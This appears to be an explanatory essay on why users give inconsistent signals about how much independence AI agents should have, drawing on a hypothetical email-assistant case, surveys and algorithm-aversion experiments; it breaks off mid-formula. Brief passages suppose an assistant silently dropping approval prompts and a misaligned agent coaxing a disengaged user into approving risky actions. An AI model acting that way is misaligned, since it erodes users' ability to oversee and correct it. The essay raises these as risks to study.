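# Inconsistent user preferences about how much independence AI assistants should have

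## What it means to be inconsistent about an assistant's independence

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions for someone, such as running commands, sending messages, booking flights or buying things. Anyone who uses one has to decide how much it may do without asking first, and people's answers are often inconsistent. They tell an agent to check with them and then approve its requests with little scrutiny, or they hand over a task and then object to how the agent did it. Developers have to build agents for these users, and the agents have to act on some view of what their users want.

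Suppose Helen, who runs a small catering business, tells her new email assistant to ask her before sending any email. Over the next two weeks, the assistant writes forty drafts and shows her a permission prompt for each, a request to approve or refuse a single action before the assistant takes it. She approves all forty without opening the drafts, and in the second week she complains that the prompts are annoying. Then a client thanks her for confirming last year's price, which she had meant to raise. She is furious that the assistant sent the confirmation, even though it was one of the forty emails she had approved.

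### What Helen said and what she did

Helen is the assistant's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The term can cover several parties at once. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) is the company Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. It applies the term to everyone whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, including Anthropic and the businesses that build products on its models. For a personal assistant like Helen's, the principal who matters is nearly always the user.

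Delegation means handing a task or a decision to someone or something else, as Helen did when she passed her correspondence to the assistant. The assistant's independence, or autonomy, is how much it then does and decides without her instruction, approval or review. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and separates it from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and an agent that runs all day unsupervised on simple work can have a lot of autonomy with only modest capability. Whether Helen's assistant should write and send every email unaided is therefore a separate question from whether it can.

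A stated preference is what a person says she wants, in a survey, an instruction or a written rule. A revealed preference is what we infer she wants from her choices, assuming she chooses what she prefers. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two as ways of telling an AI agent what to do, because people have trouble putting their preferences into words. In its example, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. This happened because the traveller never mentioned layovers, not because the agent had conflicting aims of its own.

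Helen's case is more complicated than a conflict between what she says and what she does, because her instruction and her complaint are both statements and they conflict with each other. Her choices are also hard to interpret. Each approval shows that at that moment she preferred letting the draft go to stopping to read it. It does not show that she preferred not to be asked, since no prompt offered her that option. She also left her rule in force for two weeks, which is a weak kind of choice. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists passive choice among five conditions that make people's choices more likely to differ from their real interests. Her anger is neither a statement of a rule nor a choice, but it is evidence of how much the wrong price mattered to her.

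### The separate parts of independence

Some of the apparent contradiction goes away once we ask in what ways Helen wanted the assistant to be independent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Americans about handing everyday tasks to agents, distinguishes four things: how much of the task the AI performs (execution), how far the person stays involved (collaboration), how much the AI directs the activity (leadership), and whether a human can still approve, review or override the actions that matter (authority). These can vary separately. For example, one respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

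Helen's first instruction follows the same pattern. The assistant writes every reply and decides much of what it contains, but she has the final say. Similarly, an executive may never type her own letters but still insist on signing them. It is coherent to want an assistant to do a great deal of work while having little final authority.

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) divides independence differently, separating the authority to perform a task, to break it into smaller tasks, to start it, and to modify the collaboration itself. The last matters for Helen. If the assistant noted her forty approvals and stopped asking without telling her, it would be changing the terms on which it works for her, when she had only given it the authority to write emails.

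Ranking agents on a single scale from less to more autonomy is useful for other purposes but loses these distinctions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts such scales by what they grade: the agent's task performance, the agent's role, or the user's role. Feng and colleagues grade the user's role in five steps. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent when she likes. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with it. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver steps in only to clear obstacles or sign off on consequential actions. An observer can only watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

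Helen set herself up as an approver. As in Feng and colleagues' sketch of that role, she named in advance which actions needed her approval. By the second week she was closer to an observer who never looked at the logs, although nobody had changed the assistant's design.

She asked for the final say and then did not use it, which is the part of her behaviour that no list of dimensions can reconcile.

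### Four explanations, four responses

At least four explanations fit what Helen did, and an assistant would have good reason to act differently depending on which one it accepted.

Perhaps her wish depends on context, and "any email" was shorthand. On this account, she has no interest in seeing the delivery confirmations that made up most of the forty drafts, but cares about messages to clients that mention money. Her preferences are then consistent and only her instruction was crude, much like the traveller's. The assistant should find out which emails she wants to review, for example by proposing to send delivery confirmations by itself and stop for anything with a price in it. It could not infer this from her approvals, because she approved the client's email as quickly as the rest. That also counts somewhat against the explanation, since if context were the whole story, she would probably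 have slowed down for the message with the price in it, at least if the prompt gave her any hint of its contents.

Perhaps her wish has changed. Helen set her rule on the first day, when she knew nothing about the assistant. Wheeler and colleagues, whose respondents judged hypothetical scenarios, caution that people's stated preferences may shift once they experience the errors, benefits and hassle of dealing with a real agent. Beshears and colleagues likewise include limited personal experience among their five conditions. By the twentieth good draft, Helen may have come to trust the assistant, which would make the rule out of date. The assistant should ask her once whether the rule still stands, follow it until she answers, and then follow her answer. A complaint from the second week should count for more than an instruction from the first. Her anger comes later still, but it is harder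 to interpret. A person can sensibly accept a small risk of a bad email and still be upset when one arrives, so her anger alone does not prove that she wants her old rule back.

Or Helen did want to read the drafts, as she had said, and approving them unread was a mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as proof that the guest wants more will refill the bowl, and may make things worse. The paper is about online platforms that infer what users want from their clicks, but an email assistant would make the same inference if it took forty quick approvals as a request for fewer checks. The paper points out that people choose mindlessly and short-sightedly. Both fit Helen, since reading a draft takes her a minute now and any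 trouble it saves comes later.

If that is what happened, the assistant should keep the rule and make the draft that needs reading easy to notice, for instance by showing the recipient and the price in the prompt. Showing her the same prompt a forty-first time would not help much. The assistant should also give little weight to her past approvals.

The last possibility is ambivalence, which means holding two real wishes that conflict. Helen wants an afternoon without interruptions, but she also wants to see anything sent in her name before it goes out. She was not confused when she clicked, and showing her the record of her clicks would not remove either wish.

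This ambivalence does not fit easily into the previous explanation, although Kleinberg and colleagues offer a way to make it fit. They model a person as two selves, an impulsive one that reacts first and a forward-looking one, and they count only the forward-looking self's preferences as what the person actually wants. That seems fair for potato chips but less so for Helen. Her clicking may have been impulsive, but her complaint about the prompts was not obviously so. A busy person can still want quiet after careful thought, so counting that wish as mere impulse would make ambivalence an error only by definition.

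If Helen is ambivalent, she has no single hidden preference for the assistant to discover, so more data on her clicks would not help. The assistant can instead show her the drawbacks of each arrangement and let her choose. For example, it might offer to hold all drafts for her to read at five o'clock, which would let her see everything but make her clients wait longer for replies.

Developers have begun to write guidance that covers users in this position. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. It reasoned that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the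 revision about a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it on reflection. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This is good advice for the ambivalent Helen, but it matters less for the careless Helen, because she stated her decision on the first day and an assistant that holds to it doesn't need to predict what she will decide.

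Two weeks of Helen's behaviour are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and more than one may be. She could have come to trust the assistant with delivery times and been careless about clients. If the assistant mistakes careless clicks for trust, it removes the last point at which anyone could have caught the wrong price. That is worse than the opposite mistake, which leaves her with prompts she does not need.

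That is a reason to lean towards asking, though not about everything. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid checking in more than necessary on simple tasks. They also hold that a person's reliance on the model is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. Whether Helen would endorse hers probably depends on when she is asked. She might well have done so the day before the email about the price, but she would not after it.

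### Approvals as safeguards and as evidence

Helen's approvals are meant to give her the chance to stop an action before it happens. They are also evidence of what users want, which a developer can use to train a model and an assistant can use to adapt to the person it works for. Approvals given without reading serve neither purpose. Helen approved the message with the wrong price without checking it, and the record now lists it as one she endorsed. A model trained on many such records would learn which drafts people click on, which may not be the drafts they would accept if they read them. Feng and colleagues treat meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents whose users act as approvers. They add that a misaligned agent, one whose objective runs contrary to its user's, might gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. Adding more prompts is not an obvious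 solution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that humans cannot approve each action as agents take on longer and more complex chains of them, and recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated their reliability. That is sensible if the demonstration is sound. But if a developer counts approvals as the demonstration, Helen's assistant qualifies for more independence because she approved all forty of its requests, even though nobody checked them.

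## What people say they want from AI agents

Helen's unread approvals are poor evidence of what she wants. Several research teams have instead asked people directly how much independence they would give an agent. Most respondents would let an agent do a fair amount of the work. When the question mentions permission, large majorities also want the agent to ask first. But the results depend a good deal on how researchers worded the question, and many respondents were probably describing an arrangement they had never tried.

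### Everyday tasks

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026, all of whom had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one scenario per area, picked at random. After reading a short description of a task, such as finding and booking travel, respondents stated how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole thing. Of the 2,601 answers, 16% were "none", 18% "a little", 26% "a moderate amount", 26% "a lot" and 15% "the entire amount". The averages differed by area:

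| Area of life | Average amount handed over (0 = none, 4 = all) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

These averages don't show some sharp disagreements. Personal finance is in the middle of the table, but 18.7% of the answers about it were "none" and 17.0% were "the entire amount", both above the overall rates. An agent that did half of everyone's finances would therefore suit neither group.

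Communication had the largest share of people who wanted to hand over everything, at 25.3%. But the email scenario was about drafting messages and did not mention sending them, so a respondent could hand over all the drafting and still expect to press "send" herself, which is roughly what Helen set out to do.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much of a task people wanted to hand over. Wheeler and colleagues found that each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting to hand over 0.47 points more, after adjusting for the other factors they measured. The increase was 0.20 for each point of wanting the AI to take the lead in a joint effort, and 0.07 for each point of expected savings. People who had already used AI for the task wanted to hand over 0.16 points more. Those who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted to hand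 over 0.08 points less for each point of worry. People had strong privacy concerns about finance and mental health, but these made no measurable difference after the adjustment.

These correlations are between answers each person gave within a few minutes of each other. Someone who trusts an agent with a task, wants it to lead and wants it to do most of the work may be expressing one attitude three times, so the correlations are weak evidence that raising trust would make people delegate more. Respondents were supposed to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, but the result for trust suggests that many of them still doubted its competence. If they had all accepted the premise, such doubts should not have mattered much.

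Everyone who wanted to hand over at least a little then described, in their own words, how the AI should perform the task. One researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers by type of request. About two thirds (66.2%) included a request for help or collaboration, nearly half (48.0%) included a request for the AI to do the task or take an action itself, and a quarter (25.6%) included both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", their term for arrangements like Helen's, in which the person keeps the final say.

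Yet only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person, which is weak evidence that people generally want the final say. The figure probably understates how many do, because the question did not mention approval. Someone who assumes she will see an email before it goes out has no reason to mention it.

Other surveys have explicitly offered people an intermediate level of independence, and many choose it. In *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), 272 people judged 23 everyday scenarios and chose partial delegation most often. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), 126 drivers, most of them in Germany, rated how independently an in-car agent should perform various functions. On average, they wanted the agent to suggest an action or to get their approval before carrying it out, but individual ratings varied widely and no level was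 a clear favourite.

"Partial delegation" is also a broad category. It includes both users who want a rough draft and users who want everything done except the final click, and these users need quite different agents.

### Tasks at work

Workers also have to consider that an agent that does their tasks might take their jobs. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,500 American workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. Before saying how much they wanted an AI to do a task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about losing their job.

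Workers' average rating of automation was favourable for 46.1% of the tasks. Tax preparers gave the highest possible score to having AI schedule appointments with clients. Ratings were near the bottom for having it write editors' articles or call potential vendors for logistics analysts. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks. One art director hoped AI would make the workflow less tedious but wanted "No content creation."

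Shao and colleagues also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which grades how much human involvement a task requires. At H1, the agent does the whole task alone. At H2, it needs a little human input to perform at its best. H3 is an equal partnership, in which the person and the agent do better together than either would alone. At H4, the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Shao and colleagues stress that different tasks suit different levels, so a higher level is not inherently better.

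Workers placed each task on this scale, and 52 AI researchers and practitioners chose the level they thought was feasible. At least two of these experts rated each task. The two groups agreed on 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5%, and the gap was two levels on 16.4%, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*. The experts saw more need for people than the workers did on the remaining quarter or so. Financial examiners most often chose H4 for tasks that the experts mostly put at H1. Aerospace engineers most often chose H3, while the experts mostly chose H5.

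H3, an equal partnership between workers and AI, was the workers' dominant choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Stanford News' *What workers really want from AI* misreported the 45.2% as the share of respondents who wanted this.

A more serious problem is that Shao and colleagues call these the levels that workers desire, but their question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker may think an agent needs close supervision but resent having to provide it, or think it needs none but want to stay involved because she likes the work. What people think a task needs does seem to differ from what they want. Wheeler and colleagues asked a nearly identical question about everyday tasks, and found that people's answers had no independent association with how much of the task they wanted to hand over.

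The gap between workers and experts may partly reflect workers' lower opinion of agents. About 28% of the workers voiced fears or negative feelings when they described how they might use AI. The most common concern, raised by 45% of that group, was that they could not trust its accuracy or reliability. One worker imagined an assistant that does research, and added: "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy." That worker might happily stop reviewing if the agent became reliable enough, but greater reliability would not change the preference of an art director who wants to make the content herself. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so preferences based on distrust may already have shifted.

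The ratings also depended surprisingly little on the task. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues attributed about 5% of the remaining variation in the desire for automation to differences between tasks. The figure rose to about 40% when they kept only the 238 tasks with the most agreement among workers and ratings furthest from the average, but selecting tasks this way almost guarantees a higher figure. Some of the unexplained variation is no doubt noise, but two people who do the same task often want different things from an agent, so a developer who set permissions by task alone would get many of them wrong.

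### Permission and human review

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, asked more than a thousand people from several regions of the world how AI should behave in high-stakes settings such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, its summary of this sixth round of its Global Dialogues, reports that around eight in ten preferred a system that asks before acting, even if that makes it slower.

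Eight in ten is far more than the 8.8% who brought up review or approval in Wheeler and colleagues' survey. The two surveys covered different tasks and different people, which may account for much of the difference. The wording probably matters too, since people who wouldn't think to mention approval may well choose it when offered.

*Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes a consumer survey by the consultancy Accenture in which 74% of respondents trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend, but only one in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. The first figure should be treated with some caution because Accenture sells AI services. Even if it is accurate, it is a poor guide to how many people would let an agent spend their money without asking.

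National polls tend to ask about control in a broader sense. In 2025, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, found that 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Pew's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that 57% felt they had little or no control over whether it is used. These answers cover AI that employers, shops and websites choose to use, as well as assistants people choose for themselves. Someone who wants more control over AI that others choose to use may be quite relaxed about their own assistant.

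In the newest Pew poll, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks, but largely opposed to it working without human oversight. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable.

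In most of these cases, the human reviewing the AI's work would presumably be a doctor or staff member, not the patient. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 94% of people who use AI daily at work want a person to step in when it makes a mistake, but they too may have had someone else in mind, such as support line staff. Users who want human review don't necessarily want to do it themselves, and an agent that prompts them for every action makes them do it.

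Polls about the pace of AI are even less relevant to how much independence people want agents to have, since someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could still let an agent book all her flights. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64% held that view.

The oversight people ask for also often correlates with whether their society tends to trust institutions or technology, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. About 32% of its respondents in Asia trusted AI companies, alongside lower trust in government, while the pattern was reversed in Europe. A default level of independence that suits users in one region may therefore be wrong for another.

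### How much weight the answers can bear

Most of these questions were hypothetical. Nobody lost money on a bad booking or got a free afternoon by answering them.

The format of the questions may also have pushed people towards moderate answers, because respondents with no firm view often choose the middle of a scale. This is less of a concern for Wheeler and colleagues, whose respondents chose "a lot" as often as "a moderate amount". The Human Agency Scale is more vulnerable because its midpoint, H3, is described as a partnership that outperforms either side alone, which makes it sound like the best outcome as well as the natural compromise. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of software developers, instead asked open-ended questions about where they did and did not want AI involved. The researchers then sorted the answers onto a five-level scale of autonomy. This meant developers had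 no midpoint to choose, but the researchers had to decide where vague answers belonged.

A bigger difficulty is that many respondents have little experience to draw on. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that 49% used AI chatbots (reported in The Next Web, 2026). Even using a chatbot is not the same as letting an agent act. The Collective Intelligence Project included handling money among the settings it asked about, but found that hardly anyone had delegated financial tasks to AI.

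Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were more familiar with AI than most people. More than half used language models at least daily, and 62% had a positive attitude to AI, so their answers may overstate how much the wider public would delegate. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026), which draws on consumer surveys by the trade publication PYMNTS, also links experience with AI to willingness to delegate. Using AI may make people more willing to delegate, or people who are already willing may try AI first. If using AI increases willingness, people will want to delegate more as agents spread, and today's averages will soon be out of date.

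The most important weakness, at least for Helen's case, is that respondents can say they want an agent to ask for approval without having to handle its requests. The Collective Intelligence Project did mention that an agent which asks first would be slower, but reading that is not much like dealing with forty prompts. On her first day, Helen would surely have been among the eight in ten. If reading a draft takes a minute, her rule would have taken up forty minutes over two weeks. A survey could include that estimate to see how many people still wanted the rule.

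Wheeler and colleagues asked what people would pay for automation. The median answer was $10 for a one-time service and $5 for a monthly subscription, and around three in ten answers were zero. They did not ask how much money or time people would give up to keep the final say.

It is also easy to say you want more automation. Shao and colleagues compared workers' ratings with records of how people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the usage. Shao and colleagues infer that usage records miss demand that has not yet appeared, which is plausible, especially as some of these occupations may be small or may restrict the use of chatbots. Some workers may also like the idea of automation more than they would like using it. Experiments with real stakes and records of what users approve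 are better ways to distinguish between these explanations.

### Considered answers and hurried choices

Someone defending surveys could argue that survey answers are closer to what people want than choices made in a hurry. A person answering a survey has no client waiting and no queue of prompts to clear, so she can think about which tasks matter to her and why.

Some researchers put considerable effort into making answers more thoughtful. Shao and colleagues had workers talk through their jobs in a recorded interview before rating anything. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes the Global Dialogues as a way to bring out considered judgments after participants have faced tradeoffs and disagreement. Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) describes a November 2025 deliberative poll on AI agents in which 503 people from the United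 States and India received balanced information, questioned experts and discussed the issues in small groups.

This defence works well for questions that people can settle by thinking. An editor can decide in advance to write her own articles, and a careful person can decide that no agent should move her savings without asking. The defence works less well for how often an agent should interrupt. People can't learn from discussion how they will feel about the fortieth prompt, or how much they will trust an agent after thirty-nine good drafts. Wheeler and colleagues themselves call for studies that follow users over time to see whether they keep the same boundaries after an agent succeeds or fails.

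Helen gave her first instruction calmly, before any emails were waiting, much as people answer a survey. The instruction is good evidence that she cared what went out in her name, but much weaker evidence of how often she wanted to be interrupted.

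## Choosing whether to hand a decision to a machine

In many experiments, unlike in surveys, people who want to keep control have to give something up for it. Participants earn money for accurate decisions, and they can either make those decisions themselves or leave them to an algorithm that usually does better. Many choose to decide for themselves and earn less as a result.

Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does better. It looks like the reverse of Helen's behaviour, since she asked for control and then neglected it. But people don't always resist algorithms, and distrust of machines isn't always the reason when they do.

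### Betting against a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants read the applications of real past students, including details such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model also predicted each student's performance from the same information.

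The first experiment had 361 participants in four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and also saw the right answers. A third did both, so its members could compare themselves with the model, and the last had no practice. Everyone then faced ten forecasts for money, with a dollar paid for each one within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting these, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

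Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform them. Across all five experiments, the model outperformed 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts.

Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale in the first experiment. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger, did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who excuses his own bad detour but stops trusting a satnav that makes the same error. Participants in the later experiments also thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. That might justify some patience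 with a human forecaster, but it was no reason to choose one in these experiments, because nobody could learn during the paid rounds without feedback.

The result also held when people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task on which they made nearly twice as much error as the model. In the first version of this experiment, the effect among people who had seen the model do better could have been due to chance, but it was clear in a repeat with 1,036 participants.

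Most participants who knew nothing about the model's record bet on it, so these findings don't show a general dislike of algorithms. But these participants also expected far too much of the model, so its ordinary errors were bound to disappoint them. In the larger airline experiment, people without practice thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

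Helen's anger after one wrong price and thirty-nine acceptable emails resembles this reaction, but it may not be the same bias. In the forecasting task, each error cost at most a dollar, and the model made fewer of them. One wrong price could cost Helen more than all the other drafts saved her, and she would probably not have made that mistake herself.

### Being able to change the forecast

The same researchers then looked for ways to make people more willing to use an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict how high school students had scored on a maths test. They first told participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

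When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule ten of its twenty forecasts, 73% did.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
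| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

People valued being able to adjust a forecast by two percentiles almost as much as being able to adjust it by ten, although two percentiles can do very little about an average error of 17.5. On average, those who could move a forecast by ten percentiles moved it by five, and those who could move it by two moved it by 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but were not especially concerned with how much. Groups that could adjust the forecasts also earned more than the group that couldn't, because more of their members relied on the model.

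The effect seems to last beyond the first choice. In a third experiment, people who could adjust a model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who had to accept them unchanged. They also thought better of the model and were more willing to use an algorithm again after learning how they had done.

This makes it less puzzling that Helen wanted to be able to change any email and then changed none. People may care a good deal about being able to intervene even if they intervene only a little. But the participants in these experiments saw each case before deciding whether to adjust, whereas Helen did not open her drafts.

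### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Other experiments find the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess from people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those earlier guesses.

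The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163, and revises to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. That was the average weight among people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people.

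People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's when they predicted the chart positions of songs, and even when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics who study decision-making to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight.

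These findings can be reconciled with algorithm aversion, since a person can think highly of an algorithm's advice and still not want it to make the final decision. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. They also kept control of the decision and could take as much or as little of the advice as they liked, whereas people in the admissions experiment had to hand over ten forecasts in a row.

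People also gave the advice too little weight, whatever its source. The average of hundreds of guesses is usually much better than one person's guess, so a weight well above one half would have made sense. The preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg and colleagues had people choose between its estimate and their own, rather than between its estimate and another person's. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

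An email assistant can offer both kinds of help. Its drafts are like advice, since Helen can use or ignore them. If it sent them without her, that would be more like the ten forecasts.

### What the pooled experiments show

Two meta-analyses from 2025, which combine the results of many earlier experiments, give a better idea of how common each tendency is. Both report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. In the photograph experiment, the averages differed by 0.15 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so d was 0.42. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Here, d is positive when people favoured AI and negative when they favoured humans.

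Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They propose that people favour AI only when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to call for personal treatment. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI (d = 0.27). Otherwise, they favoured humans (d = −0.50). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means that a randomly chosen rating of a human would beat a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 64% of the time, so there is still plenty of disagreement.

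Qin and colleagues also looked at each combination of the two conditions separately. After they removed eight outliers, the values of d were:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Making an AI more capable may therefore do little to win over people who want to be treated as individuals. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud, but resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

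Even in the favourable cell, results varied a lot. Qin and colleagues' estimates imply that 80% of similar studies would find a d between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find mild aversion. The theory also fits personal assistants only loosely. A job applicant who wants a human interviewer is objecting to how someone else will judge her, whereas Helen is deciding for herself what to hand over.

People may be less willing to delegate to an algorithm that is tailored to them. In *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer let participants delegate choices between lotteries. Most were happy to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest expected value, or average payout over many plays. Noticeably fewer delegated to one designed to choose as they would, based on their past choices. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason.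 People may find it easier to trust an algorithm with a simple, known goal than one that is supposed to know what they want, which would be a problem for assistants designed to learn their users' preferences.

### Warm words and cautious choices

Helen was stricter in her instruction than in her behaviour, but Qin and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. Appreciation of AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. People can speak well of an AI and then hold back when they have to rely on it, so Helen's case doesn't show that people generally delegate more than they say they want to.

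This comparison is between studies, so it does not show that the same people said one thing and did another. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) did follow individuals, but only eight. They played a form of chess in which one partner picks the type of piece to move and the other picks the move. On each turn, the player chose one role and left the other to an AI. Before playing, all eight had said which role they would prefer with weaker, similar and stronger partners. Only three behaved as they had said. The other five may not have changed their minds, since nobody told the players how strong their AI partner was.

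The second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), covers 440 effects from about 76,000 participants in two decades of consumer research. On average, participants slightly preferred humans to AI (d = −0.21). This aversion, too, was weaker in studies that more closely resembled real life, and it had shrunk towards zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgments of how competent AI is.

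The two meta-analyses may be compatible. If the difference between a human and a machine affects people's opinions more than their actual choices, both appreciation and aversion should shrink as studies get closer to real decisions. This explanation is speculative, and some of the findings do conflict. For instance, Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was more pronounced for physical robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses.

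The trend over time probably matters more for AI agents. The articles that Qin and colleagues list in their supplement all date from 2022 or earlier, so the participants in those studies were judging much weaker systems than today's. Their figure of −0.50 is a poor guide to how people would respond to a current agent.

### Distrust of machines or a wish to decide

Someone who won't let an algorithm decide may distrust algorithms, or she may want to make the decision herself, like the art director who wanted no AI-made content. Offering people a human delegate as well can help tell these motives apart. Dietvorst and colleagues did something similar in their last admissions experiment, in which participants bet on either the model's forecasts or a stranger's. People who had seen the model's errors were again less likely to choose it, so pride in their own forecasts can't explain the whole effect.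 Participants were, however, more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, though Dietvorst and colleagues caution that this compares separate experiments.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred a past participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the wish to adjust forecasts isn't specific to machines either.

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports the most direct test. In two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, each participant decided separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated to both less than they should have, even after learning that both performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of machines were the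 main obstacle. The researchers suggest that much of what looks like algorithm aversion is a general preference for making one's own decisions.

Economists distinguish two reasons for valuing a decision. Its instrumental value is the better result a person expects from making it herself. Its intrinsic value is whatever the deciding is worth to her apart from the result. In simple terms, she keeps a decision when

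the payoff she expects from deciding + the intrinsic value of deciding > the payoff she expects from delegating

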